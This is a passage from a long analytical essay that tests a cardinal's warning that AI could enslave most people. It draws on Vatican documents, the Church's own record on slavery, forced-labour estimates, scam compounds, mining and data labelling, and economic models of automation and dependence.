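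In the structural case, nobody has to act maliciously. A poor country can rent AI for its hospitals, schools and tax office from a foreign supplier for far less than it would cost to build its own. Its neighbours make the same choice for the same reason, and it is sensible for each of them. Twenty years later, three or four suppliers could paralyse half the world's governments by switching off a service, and few ministers would risk offending them. Punishing any one official would not end this dependence.

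These cases call for different remedies. Courts and elections, if they still function, can stop officials who misuse a system. Testing and a human office that can reverse mistakes would help against accidents, and consumer law could forbid some designs. Structural causes are harder to address because competitors would have to agree to act together, or someone would have to change who owns the systems. A campaign against misuse in the narrow sense would stop the first government but would not help people in the other cases.

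In practice, the causes overlap. The government that assigns forced labour could do so more easily if companies had already built the identity system for sound commercial reasons. Paragraph 53 of *Antiqua et nova* describes a similar sequence, in which a few powerful companies control the main applications, no individual can oversee all the data, and the resulting lack of accountability creates the risk that someone will manipulate AI for gain or to steer public opinion. On this reading, the cardinal's "misuse" is the last step in a process that begins with concentrated control of AI, and preventing it would mean addressing that concentration first.

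### Enslavement in the Vatican texts

Francis did not use the word "slavery" in the G7 speech. He came nearest when he warned of greater injustice between "dominant and oppressed social classes", and argued that people would have no hope if others took away their power to decide about their own lives and left them dependent on the choices of machines. Of the five senses of slavery, domination fits this best, since he was describing people who lose control to something they can't overrule. The fit is imperfect, because a machine that follows its programming has no whims, and the real master may be whoever installed it. His remedies were mostly political. He wanted human control over the choices AI programs make and a ban on weapons that select and kill people by themselves. He also backed the Rome Call of 2020, a set of ethical principles for AI. He concluded that everyone must use AI well,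 but that politicians have to create the conditions for it.

*Antiqua et nova* has two explicit references to enslavement, and neither has a human master. In paragraph 68, the dicasteries considered what happens if companies use AI to replace workers. Human labour might lose its economic value, and the logical end would be a world of "humanity enslaved to efficiency", where people are a cost to cut. The enslavement is metaphorical, since nobody owns these people or forces them to work. The concrete danger is mass poverty because no one wants their labour. In paragraphs 69 and 70, the dicasteries proposed that AI should assist human judgement without replacing it, and that governments should give high priority to employment, job security and just wages.

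The other reference, in paragraph 105, is religious. The dicasteries argued that people who turn to AI as something greater than themselves are worshipping a human product, and that humanity "becomes enslaved to its own work". The Bible often describes idolatry in this way. The nearest of the five senses is voluntary servitude, because the worshippers maintain it themselves and could stop. A few pages later, the dicasteries quoted the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who feared the growing number of people accustomed from childhood to "desire only what machines can give". La Boétie had said much the same about people born under a tyrant. The Vatican note recommends education and a deeper spiritual life, which are reasonable remedies for a servitude of habit.

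The passages that best match the cardinal's warning don't mention slavery. In paragraph 53, the dicasteries wrote that powerful companies can exercise forms of control "as subtle as they are invasive", which they could use to manipulate consciences and elections. In paragraph 93, they called it unjustifiable to use AI surveillance to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit "a few at the expense of the many". Both passages describe domination, and the remedies are regulators, transparency and public accountability. Paragraph 67 is closer to the delivery rider's situation, describing workers who have to keep pace with machines under automated surveillance and gradually lose their skills. This could be domination or just a bad job, depending on whether the workers can leave.

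The cardinal's lectures described a danger to all of humanity, so his warning that most people could become slaves seemed out of character. It seems much less so alongside the note he signed, in which the dicasteries warned, quoting an earlier text, of benefit for the few "at the price of the impoverishment of many". He may have been restating, in stronger language, what his own department had already published. If so, by "slaves" he more likely meant people who are dominated and economically dependent than people who are legally owned.

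Leo XIV included the heading "Breaking the chains of new forms of slavery" in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Francis had already devoted his 2015 World Day of Peace message to modern slavery, including trafficking and forced labour. Leo discusses unemployment under the dignity of work, but he places slavery in the next part of the chapter, on protecting freedom "against dependencies and commercialization", directly after a heading on dependencies and societal control. This arrangement suggests that Leo, too, distinguishes losing a job from losing one's freedom, and that he sees the new slavery as the extreme form of dependence and control.

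His examples include people condemned to data labelling, model training and content moderation, according to *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church’s needle on slavery, just war* (McLellan, 2026), an article for the National Catholic Reporter. Data labellers tag pictures and text so that AI systems can learn from them. Content moderators look at violent or abusive material so that other users won't have to. These workers are part of the digital supply chain, the sequence of jobs and materials behind a finished AI product.

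Which sense of slavery applies to them depends on what "condemned" means. Under the ILO's definition, a labeller is in forced labour if her employer keeps her passport or threatens her family, but not if she does the work because every other job in town pays less, although she may well still be under her employer's domination. Leo's examples therefore range from a crime to a grievance, and they involve a limited group of workers, whereas the cardinal's claim concerned most people. Better AI could reduce the demand for this work, which would end that form of servitude but might leave the workers poorer.

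The opening paragraphs are more useful for understanding society as a whole. Leo contrasted two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, the people had "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", and the project collapsed into confusion. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah consulted the families before he started, and gave each its own section of the ruined wall to rebuild. Leo's remedy for concentrated power is to have many builders, each with some responsibility. In paragraph 6, he observed that most people are now watching the change from a distance and hoping for the best. They resemble the subjects La Boétie described, though he thought that subjects could bring down a tyrant merely by withdrawing support. Onlookers of the AI race could withdraw their money, data and votes, but it is less clear what other support they could withdraw.

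Nehemiah's families had a physical wall to rebuild and knew which stretch was theirs. Leo's image is appealing, but it leaves open who would assign the sections today and how anyone would make the largest companies accept a small section.

### Domination, colonialism and the critics

Leo returned to the subject on 21 August 2026, when he addressed the International Catholic Legislators Network, a group of Catholic officeholders. In *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’*, a Fortune report, Gioino (2026) quoted him describing "a subtle form of domination" in which algorithms determine who is seen and who stays invisible. He extended the description to platforms that shape public debate without accountability, and to employers who put optimizing systems before workers' dignity.

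This is close to what Philip Pettit means by domination. The complaint about platforms is that nobody can hold them to account, which makes their power uncontrolled even when they use it harmlessly. Leo's remedies fit this diagnosis because they control power instead of relying on its owners to be kind. He asked for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and a political system that does its job. The example of the workers fits less well, because an employer can treat people badly without having much power over them.

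He also warned that AI could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism", with poorer countries increasingly dependent on wealthier ones for the technology. This is the Vatican statement that comes closest to the cardinal's claim about "most people". Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which together have about 1.75 billion people, so nearly four in five people live elsewhere. But some of those other countries are rich enough to bargain or build their own systems, and a country's dependence does not by itself show that its people are enslaved, since they may still live with little interference.

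Three months later, on 23 November, Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's commission on AI, gave an address at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome called "Breaking the Chains of New Forms of Slavery in the Age of AI". The title repeats the encyclical's heading almost word for word. According to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age*, he wanted education to teach the young to love truth, to be humble about what they know and to want peace. Such education addresses slavery only if the word means something like surrendered judgement, since a content moderator kept at work by threats has more need of a labour inspector.

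The encyclical divided the Trump administration. Gioino reported that Vice President JD Vance praised it, while others dismissed the warning. The administration had been trying to loosen federal rules on AI since it repealed President Biden's executive order in January 2025, so some of its members were bound to object to a pope who wanted more oversight.

Christopher Hale, a political consultant who writes a newsletter about Leo, told Fortune that the pope's religious language can bring into the mainstream a left-wing critique that might otherwise have only "marginal support" among Americans. Hale meant this as praise, but a critic could use the same remark to argue that Leo is lending the Church's authority to ordinary hostility towards big companies. That charge would be fairer if the Vatican objected only to companies, but *Antiqua et nova* also condemned surveillance that controls how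 believers practise their faith and warned against scoring citizens by their behaviour, which are things that governments do. Hale thought that Leo appealed to populists on the right as much as those on the left.

A better objection is that regulation concentrates power too. If the danger is that a few people will control AI, a strong regulator may just become one of them, and a government that can stop a dangerous system can also commandeer it. The Vatican's partial answer is subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do well. In paragraph 110 of the Vatican note, the dicasteries applied it to AI, giving families, companies, governments and international bodies each a share of the task. In August, Leo likewise asked that no single ideology or interest dictate the values in AI systems. These principles are sensible, but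 some systems may be so powerful that only a national government, or several together, could supervise them. Subsidiarity would then assign the task to those governments, leaving the problem of concentrated power unresolved.

The word "slavery" is also open to criticism. Leo's heading covers people who may be in forced labour, while the dicasteries applied the same language to efficiency and idolatry. Readers who see it used for all of these may conclude that it means little more than "bad". The defence is that a pope writes to move consciences as well as to classify wrongs, and that the word makes comfortable readers think about the people behind their screens. This defence works for the content moderators, but much less well for efficiency, which is not a person who could free slaves or be jailed for holding them.

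### The Church's own record

The Church's own history with slavery bears on how much trust its warnings deserve. In 1452, Pope Nicholas V issued *Dum diversas*, a bull (formal papal decree) authorizing King Afonso V of Portugal to conquer Muslims, pagans and other enemies of Christ and reduce them to perpetual servitude. This was literal slavery, in which people could be owned permanently. Portuguese ships had already been bringing captives from West Africa for about a decade, so the pope did not start the trade, but he gave it the approval of the highest religious authority its merchants recognized.

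Later popes moved in the other direction, slowly and unevenly. Paul III declared in 1537 that the Indigenous peoples of the Americas must not lose their liberty or property, and Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839. Yet in 1866 the Holy Office, the forerunner of today's doctrinal dicastery, told a missionary bishop in Ethiopia that slavery considered in itself was not contrary to natural or divine law. Leo XIII firmly condemned slavery in *In plurimis*, a letter he sent to the bishops of Brazil in May 1888, days before Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. He presented the popes as long-standing defenders of slaves and listed those who had spoken up for them, but did not mention *Dum diversas*.

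Besides being Portuguese, the cardinal is connected to this history through his dicastery. In March 2023, it and the dicastery for integral human development, which Czerny heads, issued a joint statement repudiating the "doctrine of discovery", the legal theory that Christian powers could claim the lands of non-Christian peoples. They denied that the doctrine had ever been part of Catholic teaching. They acknowledged that *Dum diversas* and two later bulls had failed to reflect the equal dignity and rights of Indigenous peoples, but did not formally revoke the bulls. The statement focused on Indigenous peoples and dealt at most indirectly with the Africans whom Portugal had enslaved under the same bulls. McLellan reported that Leo XIV revisited slavery in *Magnifica Humanitas* as one of the Church's most fraught past teachings.

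This record weakens any claim that the Church can be relied on to recognize slavery early, since the Holy Office was still defending slavery in principle a year after the United States had abolished it. The record doesn't make the warnings about AI false. It could even be a reason to listen to them, because an institution that once approved of slavery has direct experience of how respectable people come to accept it.

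The 2023 statement also shows how the word "misuse" can mislead. The dicasteries wrote that colonial powers had manipulated the contents of the bulls for political purposes to justify immoral acts. That may be a fair description of how governments later used the bulls to claim land in the Americas, but not of the role *Dum diversas* played in slavery. Nicholas V had granted permission in that bull to enslave people, so a king who enslaved them was using it as he intended.

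## Forced labour connected with AI today

Read literally, the cardinal's warning is about people who can't leave their work. Researchers have estimated how many people are in this position, and some of those people already use AI every day.

### How many people are in forced labour

The latest worldwide estimate of forced labour seems to be for 2021. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the ILO, the IOM (the UN's migration agency) and the anti-slavery group Walk Free, estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day that year, or 3.5 in every thousand. Private employers and criminals held 86% of them, and states held the rest, mostly by abusing prison labour and conscription. Walk Free's *Global findings* still gives the 2021 figures, and the ILO reused the 27.6 million in a later study of the profits from forced labour, according to the trade site Just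 Style.

Most of the estimate comes from household surveys. Interviewers in 68 countries asked 77,914 people whether they or their close relatives had worked against their will, for how long, and what form the coercion took, and the answers covered 628,598 people. For countries without a survey, statisticians used a model based on region and the number of migrant workers. The total is an average over time, so someone held for six months of a five-year period adds 0.1 to it.

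The surveys found too few cases of sexual exploitation to estimate its extent alone, so the statisticians also used records of trafficking victims whom the IOM and its partners had helped. For forced labour imposed by states, they reviewed the comments of the ILO's supervisory bodies, then other sources.

Gaps in the method probably make the total too low. Interviewers did not visit institutions or dangerous areas, and the surveys missed captives who had no close family left to mention them. There were no surveys in North America, so the statisticians grouped it with most of Europe. They also left out children whom armed groups had recruited. The timing of the interviews is a more important limitation here. Nearly all took place in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed and before scam compounds became a large industry, so the estimate is a baseline that can't show AI's effects since then.

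### Scam compounds

The clearest link between AI and forced labour is in South-East Asia, where crime syndicates hold workers in guarded compounds and make them defraud strangers online, often by posing as a lover or an investment adviser. For *A Wicked Problem* (2026), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 19 victims and drew on the testimony of several dozen more. The victims described working 16 to 19 hours a day, sometimes for months without a day off. Most had lost their passports. Managers tortured people who missed their targets, sometimes in front of the morning assembly, and shut others in dark rooms for days.

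Most of the victims received some wages, but none got the full salary they had been promised. Much of it went to fines and invented debts. After he arrived, one man from Bangladesh had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to bring in $200,000. Some people had to pay a "bill" of several thousand dollars before they could leave, and the syndicates demanded ransoms of up to $100,000 from families.

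One estimate in the UN report values the industry in the Mekong region at $43.8 billion a year. Divided among 300,000 workers, that is roughly $146,000 each, close to the $133,000 a year in the Bangladeshi man's contract. This revenue explains both the trouble the syndicates go to and the recruitment fees of $500 to $7,000 per person reported in Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026), a summary of the latest report from the UN's drugs and crime office.

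Nobody knows how many of these workers are captives. The figure of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries covers the whole workforce, including managers and people who came willingly. The German broadcaster DW reported that the head of the IOM, Amy Pope, gave the same number for people caught up in the network. But the Burmese news outlet DVB (2026) reported that the IOM put the number trafficked in the tens of thousands, while UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026) put it at hundreds of thousands a year. Working in a scam centre also doesn't necessarily mean being held captive. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) found that the centres also operate from prisons, apartments and small offices.

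People held captive easily meet the test for forced labour. Someone who came knowing that he would commit fraud also meets it once the guards refuse to let him go. The UN human rights office concluded that conditions "in many cases also amounted to slavery or servitude", most starkly where operators bought and sold people, sometimes through online marketplaces. ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (2026), a joint statement by UN agencies and other bodies, describes the victims as often educated, multilingual and good with computers.

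AI is part of the daily work of people trafficked into online scam operations. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a target's messages and asked for a reply, or had ChatGPT translate and polish their own drafts. Syndicates also used face-swapping software for short video calls. According to OHCHR, criminals have begun using AI to search social media for people in financial trouble, whom they can approach with false job offers.

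### Minerals for chips and batteries

Mining has a weaker connection with AI. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has supplied roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt in recent years. Most came from industrial mines, but people dug some with hand tools. Amnesty International and the Congolese group Afrewatch reported in 2016 that children there worked up to 12 hours a day for a dollar or two. UNICEF had estimated that about 40,000 children worked in mines across the south of the country. Researchers from Bayreuth and Bukavu have since studied why girls go into cobalt mining, according to Freedom Fund's *Slavery Research Bulletin* (2026).

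Most adult diggers probably fall outside both legal tests. They sell what they find to traders who set the price, and they can stop, although they may have no other way to feed themselves. Work this dangerous is illegal for children whether or not anyone forces them. A digger is in forced labour if a debt to a trader keeps him from leaving, or if armed men make him work. UN experts reported in 2024 that M23, a rebel group that had seized the mining town of Rubaya, was forcing local people to widen the roads used to carry coltan out. Coltan is the ore of a metal used in electronics.

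The ILO's estimate gives a very rough upper limit on the number of people forced to work in mining. Outside the sex industry, private employers held about 17 million people in forced labour. Services, manufacturing, construction, farming and domestic work accounted for 87% of the adults. The remaining 13%, a little over two million people at most, includes fishers, beggars and people forced into crime as well as miners, many of whom would have been digging for gold or stone.

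Little of this mining is for AI. Electric cars and phones use far more cobalt than data centres do, and a buyer usually can't tell who mined a given kilogram. In 2024 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Apple, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two others, brought on behalf of Congolese children killed or injured in mining accidents. The judges held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the people who ran the mines. So, at least under the US law at issue, a company can profit from forced labour in its supply chain without being legally responsible for it.

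### Data labelling and content moderation

Pope Leo XIV included data labellers and content moderators in his encyclical's discussion of new slavery. The best-known cases come from Kenya. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI so that its systems could learn to filter them out. The workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. In a separate case, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya.

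None of that is forced labour by itself, but Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, alleged forced labour and trafficking when he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. He said that the job advertisement had hidden what the work was. If a court accepts this, he never validly consented. He would still have to show that he faced a penalty for leaving. Moderators from abroad may be able to show this if an employer used their immigration status against them, because the ILO counts threats of deportation as a form of coercion in its surveys. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the case against Meta to go ahead in Kenya but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

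Some prisoners in Finland volunteer to label data for about €1.50 an hour. If a prison instead compelled them to do this work for a private company's benefit, the ILO would probably count it as forced labour imposed by the state.

No reliable count of labellers exists. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work, a category that includes many labellers along with translators, designers and programmers. Even the higher figure is only about 5% of the world's population, and nearly all of these people are free to stop working. The ILO responded to their problems in June 2026 by adopting a treaty on working conditions rather than on slavery. Human Rights Watch welcomed the treaty as a major step for millions of workers in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

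Many people would object to discussing these jobs as slavery because low pay and harsh conditions don't amount to it, and they are right about most labellers and most diggers, who can quit. But pay is a poor test of slavery, since captives in the compounds often receive wages and volunteers receive none.

The objection also applies in part to the ILO's total. The most common form of coercion was withheld wages, which affected 36% of victims. This is a real penalty, because someone owed three months' pay loses it by leaving. But one in five victims had been threatened with dismissal, which the statisticians counted as an abuse of vulnerability, and a sceptic could fairly say that many ordinary jobs carry the same threat. Without those cases, the total would still be more than 20 million people.

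### Whether AI will increase or reduce forced labour

AI could free captive scam workers by making them unnecessary. Gressel and colleagues mapped a scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of them did scripted chatting, either making first contact or building trust. Senior staff handled the final stage, when the target pays. The researchers then had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI system posing as a human. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. The experiment was small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours' training who lacked a real scammer's practice and fear. Still, the AI models in the experiment are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better.

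When the researchers spoke to insiders, the syndicates had not replaced their captives with AI, and the insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper. That may not last, but falling AI prices would reduce recruitment before they freed anyone. A syndicate that has already paid $7,000 for a man will keep him for as long as he earns more than his food and guards cost, even if it would no longer buy another. If his work becomes worthless, the syndicate may still ransom him or sell him into another kind of forced labour. There is little sign that recruitment has fallen. Pope told reporters in July 2026 that the IOM was seeing many more cases, according to DW.

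There is better evidence that AI makes each captive more productive. Translation lets a worker who speaks only English defraud people in Arabic or Portuguese, and some syndicates were testing systems that let one person hold several conversations at once. A more productive captive brings in more money, which gives the syndicate a stronger reason to acquire others, at least until it runs short of people to defraud. So AI probably increases forced labour in the compounds in the near term and may reduce it later. Trafficking statistics can't yet show whether this is happening. People forced into crime made up 8% of the victims whom authorities detected in 2024, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026), but that figure depends on how hard the police look.

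Automation is more likely to eliminate labellers' jobs than to improve them, because AI systems can now do much of the simpler tagging. Labellers who were free to quit gain nothing from this and lose an income, and people without an income are easier to recruit with false job offers.

AI can also help investigators. A team led by the University of Cambridge used machine learning to map the suppliers of the car, chocolate and clothing industries. According to Freedom Fund's summary, over 70% of components came through supply chains that included firms linked to forced labour. That share is so high that the map is of limited use to an inspector choosing which factory to visit, and it identifies firms rather than victims. In 2020, Gavin McDonald and colleagues came closer to locating victims by training a model on the movements of about 16,000 fishing vessels. It classified between 14% and 26%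 of them as high-risk, with as many as 100,000 crew on board, but someone still has to board the ships to check. Courts convicted 24% more traffickers in 2024 than in 2022, according to Global Issues, but the UN credited better work by national authorities, and it isn't clear that AI contributed.

The compounds are large enough to see from space, and survivors described police officers entering them to collect money from the managers. Finding the victims is therefore often not the main difficulty, and better detection does little where officials already know about a compound.

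### The distance from "most people"

Forced labour would have to grow more than 140-fold to include half the world's population. Between 2016 and 2021, the rate rose from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand people. At that pace, a majority would be in forced labour in about 25,000 years. This calculation is not a forecast, but it shows how little the existing trend supports the literal warning.

The part connected with AI is much smaller. Even if every worker in the scam compounds were a captive and all the miners, fishers, beggars and others in the ILO's remainder worked for the AI industry, the total would be under three million, or about one person in 3,000. These assumptions are far too generous.

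Criminals are also badly placed to enslave most people. Holding more captives takes more guards, locked buildings and bribed officials, and the criminals make their money by stealing savings from a much larger free population. Only governments have ever forced millions of people into labour within a few years, and they hold 3.9 million of today's victims. For most people to become slaves in the literal sense, states would almost certainly have to do most of the enslaving.

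## Whether people whose work is no longer needed would lose their freedom

People could become dependent on the owners of AI without anyone forcing them to work. If machines did most jobs for less than it costs to keep a person, most people would have nothing to sell, and would live on whatever the owners or a government chose to pay them. No report shows the cardinal making this argument, but economists and AI researchers have worked out most of its steps. It has four premises:

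1. AI comes to do most paid work more cheaply than people can.
2. Most people then live on income that others grant them.
3. The grantors can withdraw that income.
4. Living at another's discretion is domination.

If all four hold, most people would be in the position of the woman on the cancellable stipend. No court would call her a slave, so the argument supports the cardinal's warning only if "slave" has its republican sense of anyone who has a master.

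### A bargain over wages

Suppose a job yields 100 to an employer, and the worker could live on 30 without it, from a vegetable plot and some savings that nobody can take from her. The 30 is her outside option, which means what a person can live on after refusing or losing a job. Any wage between 30 and 100 leaves both better off than no deal, so they have a gain of 70 to divide. If they split it equally, her wage is 30 + 35 = 65 and the employer keeps 35.

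Now an AI system can do the job for 40. The employer won't pay her more than that, so the gain from hiring her shrinks to 10, and an equal split gives her 35. She does the same work as before for little more than half the pay. If the cost of AI then falls to 20, no wage suits both sides, because the employer won't pay more than 20 and she won't accept less than 30. She loses the job and lives on her plot and savings.

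A government could raise her outside option to 60 with a grant of 30, giving her nearly as much as she first earned. The extra 30 could instead come from an asset she owns, such as shares in an investment fund. Her income would be 60 either way, but only the grant would give the government power over her, because the government could cancel it.

| Situation | Her income | What the other side could cost her by walking away | What she could cost the other side |
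|---|---|---|---|
| Job, no AI | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| Job, AI costs 40 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| No job, AI costs 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| No job, revocable grant | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| No job, owned asset | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that the employer has no other candidate. In the original job, either side could make the other lose 35 by ending the arrangement, which gave her some protection. When AI cuts her wage to 35, she becomes poorer but less dependent on her boss, since she would lose only 5 if she lost the job. The revocable grant makes her richer again, but she can't threaten the government with any loss in return. The government could ask her for anything that she would mind less than losing 30, such as staying away from a protest.

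### Whether AI will do most paid work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, models an economy that no longer needs workers. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

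He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment, which does not. AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back growth. People may keep some supplementary work if computers are more useful elsewhere. But no one can earn more than a computer would cost to do the same job, which is why the wage in the example could not exceed 40 and then 20.

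This cap on wages, together with growing computing power, drives labour's share of income towards zero. If *H* is the computing power needed to replicate all human work and *Q* is the power of all computers, labour's share can't exceed *H* / (*Q* + *H*). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, which gives about 10^28 for eight billion people. He also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54, which would reduce labour's share to practically nothing. He puts the capacity of present computers at about 10^21, far below the human total. But the comparison with brains may be misleading, because if AI can do a job with much less computing power than a brain has, the cap on that job's wage will be lower and take effect sooner.

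Firms might automate even if their managers would rather not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies which insist on human staff or close human oversight will lose ground to competitors that don't. The law adds to the pressure, because employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions, and AI has few equivalent costs. The supply of skilled people may also shrink before AI is better at the work, because a student who expects AI to do accountancy soon has less reason to study it, and a firm that expects the same has less reason to train her.

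One reason to doubt that AI will take over most work is that some jobs may not be worth automating even if AI could do them. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's own view that many jobs may survive because they matter too little to growth. Computing power might go to fusion research, for example, while people continued to run hotels. That would be only modest comfort to the hotel workers, because their wages would stay below the cost of automating their jobs.

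Physical work may also resist automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which machines never learn some essential physical task, and in which physical and mental work each earn a fixed fraction of income. If the fraction for physical work is 30%, labour still earns 30% of income however powerful computers become. This result depends on the assumption that machines never learn the task, which seems too strong now that AI models have begun to control robots.

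A third possibility is that people will have to check what AI does. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification, because unchecked AI agents can produce work that looks valuable and isn't. People would therefore still be needed to set goals, verify results and accept liability. This seems right for now, given how imperfectly developers control their systems. It is less clear that checking could employ billions of people, since software already checks some mathematical proofs line by line, and one expert with good tools may be able to supervise many agents.

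Economists often appeal to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. By analogy, people would always find something to do, because a computer busy with fusion research can't also plan weddings. Restrepo replies that when one country is large enough, it makes both goods itself and its costs set the prices. AI would be the large country. Comparative advantage guarantees that somebody would pay for human work, but not that anyone could live on the wage. In the example, the employer would still hire the woman for less than 20, and she is right to refuse.

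All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose influence. A society in which millions of people were losing their livelihoods might well interrupt that progress by voting for limits or by becoming too unstable to build data centres.

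### The American labour market in 2026

American workers received 52.8% of output as pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000. The 52.8% labour share was the lowest since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began recording it in 1947, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Corporate profits rose 9% in the same quarter.

Workers were producing more without being able to buy more. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site Indeed, reported that output per hour in the first quarter was 2.9% higher than a year earlier. BLS (2026) reported that output per hour rose again in the second quarter, at an annual rate of 1.4%, while hourly pay after inflation was 0.1% lower than a year earlier.

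This is roughly what the early stages of Restrepo's model would look like, but it could have other causes. In the second quarter, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7% before adjusting for inflation and fell at a rate of 3.1% after, so consumer prices must have been rising at nearly 6% a year. Labour's share falls whenever firms raise their prices faster than their labour costs per unit of output, and a burst of inflation can cause that without AI. The share was also declining long before AI agents were available.

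The unemployment rate gives the argument little support. It was 4.1% in October 2026 and had been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, but it would probably have risen if AI had displaced a large part of the workforce.

Layoff counts are the most quoted figures and probably the weakest evidence. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), and employers blamed AI for 28% of them. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gives the firm's totals for cuts attributed to AI as 142,393 from January to November and 214,218 since 2023.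 The larger total is about one in every 750 American jobs. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first eleven months than a year earlier, even though those blamed on AI had more than doubled.

These counts depend on what employers choose to say. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors it is modernizing, and another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast think a company's plan has to name the work that AI changes. The counts also miss people a firm never hired. That could matter a good deal because, according to CFi.CN, AI was affecting workers early in their careers more than others.

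AI had not made most American workers unnecessary by late 2026. The figures are a poor guide to the next decade, because AI systems are improving much faster than new statistics come out. They also measure income and employment, and a person can lose income without coming under someone else's control. The evidence for the argument would be stronger if the share of adults in work fell while output grew, and households got more and more of their income from payments that someone could cancel.

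### Whether people would need grants

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of total income falls. If workers receive 60 out of a total of 100 today and 90 out of 9,000 later, their share falls from 60% to 1% while their pay rises by half. Restrepo concludes that something like this would happen. In his model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, so people as a group could still live on what they earn from work.

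His proof uses a thought experiment in which a small cross-section of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces things in the old way. They would produce as much as they did before AGI. If their wages outside were lower than that, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces the highest output possible, so wages outside can't have fallen below that level.

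The proof works only if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the people in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would help to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

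That last step seems of little comfort to most people. Everyone has one body to work with, but land and other wealth are divided very unequally. The poorer half of the world's adults owns about 2% of its wealth. If rents rose enough to make up for lower wages on average, landlords would get richer while their tenants earned less and paid more rent.

Scarce land changes the forecast considerably. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy in which a fixed resource, such as land, accounts for a tenth of output. Wages peaked after about ten years, and labour was no longer scarce after about 25, even though machines never learned every task. Without the fixed resource, wages in a similar economy could keep growing indefinitely.

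Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people would stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they would struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI companies outbid households for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing might then become unaffordable, even while entertainment cost almost nothing.

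The speed of change also matters. Restrepo finds that wages adjust smoothly if a shortage of computing power holds automation back, because firms automate a job only when they have computers to spare. But if nobody yet knows how to automate a job, firms switch as soon as somebody finds out, and pay can drop suddenly. Workers in the remaining jobs might earn very high wages for a while. Even if Restrepo is right about the total, a translator whose wages have collapsed can't live on a surgeon's extra pay unless someone transfers part of it to her.

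People would therefore probably need grants. That depends more on whether wages can still buy land, food and energy, and on how many people own assets, than on labour's share of income.

### Whether the payments could stop

Hundreds of millions of retired people already live on government payments, and few of them seem to have lost their freedom. The law sets their pensions, they can sue if a payment doesn't arrive, and they vote in large numbers. A universal income would have even more defenders, because nearly every voter would receive it. In a working democracy, a minister couldn't punish a woman for going to a protest by cancelling her payment.

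Kulveit and colleagues doubt that democracy would keep working this way. Governments have listened to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and workers as well as voters. If most revenue came from AI companies, governments would need their citizens less. Redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people rely on the state just when the state had less reason to care about them, and the state "would now have gained economic leverage over humans".

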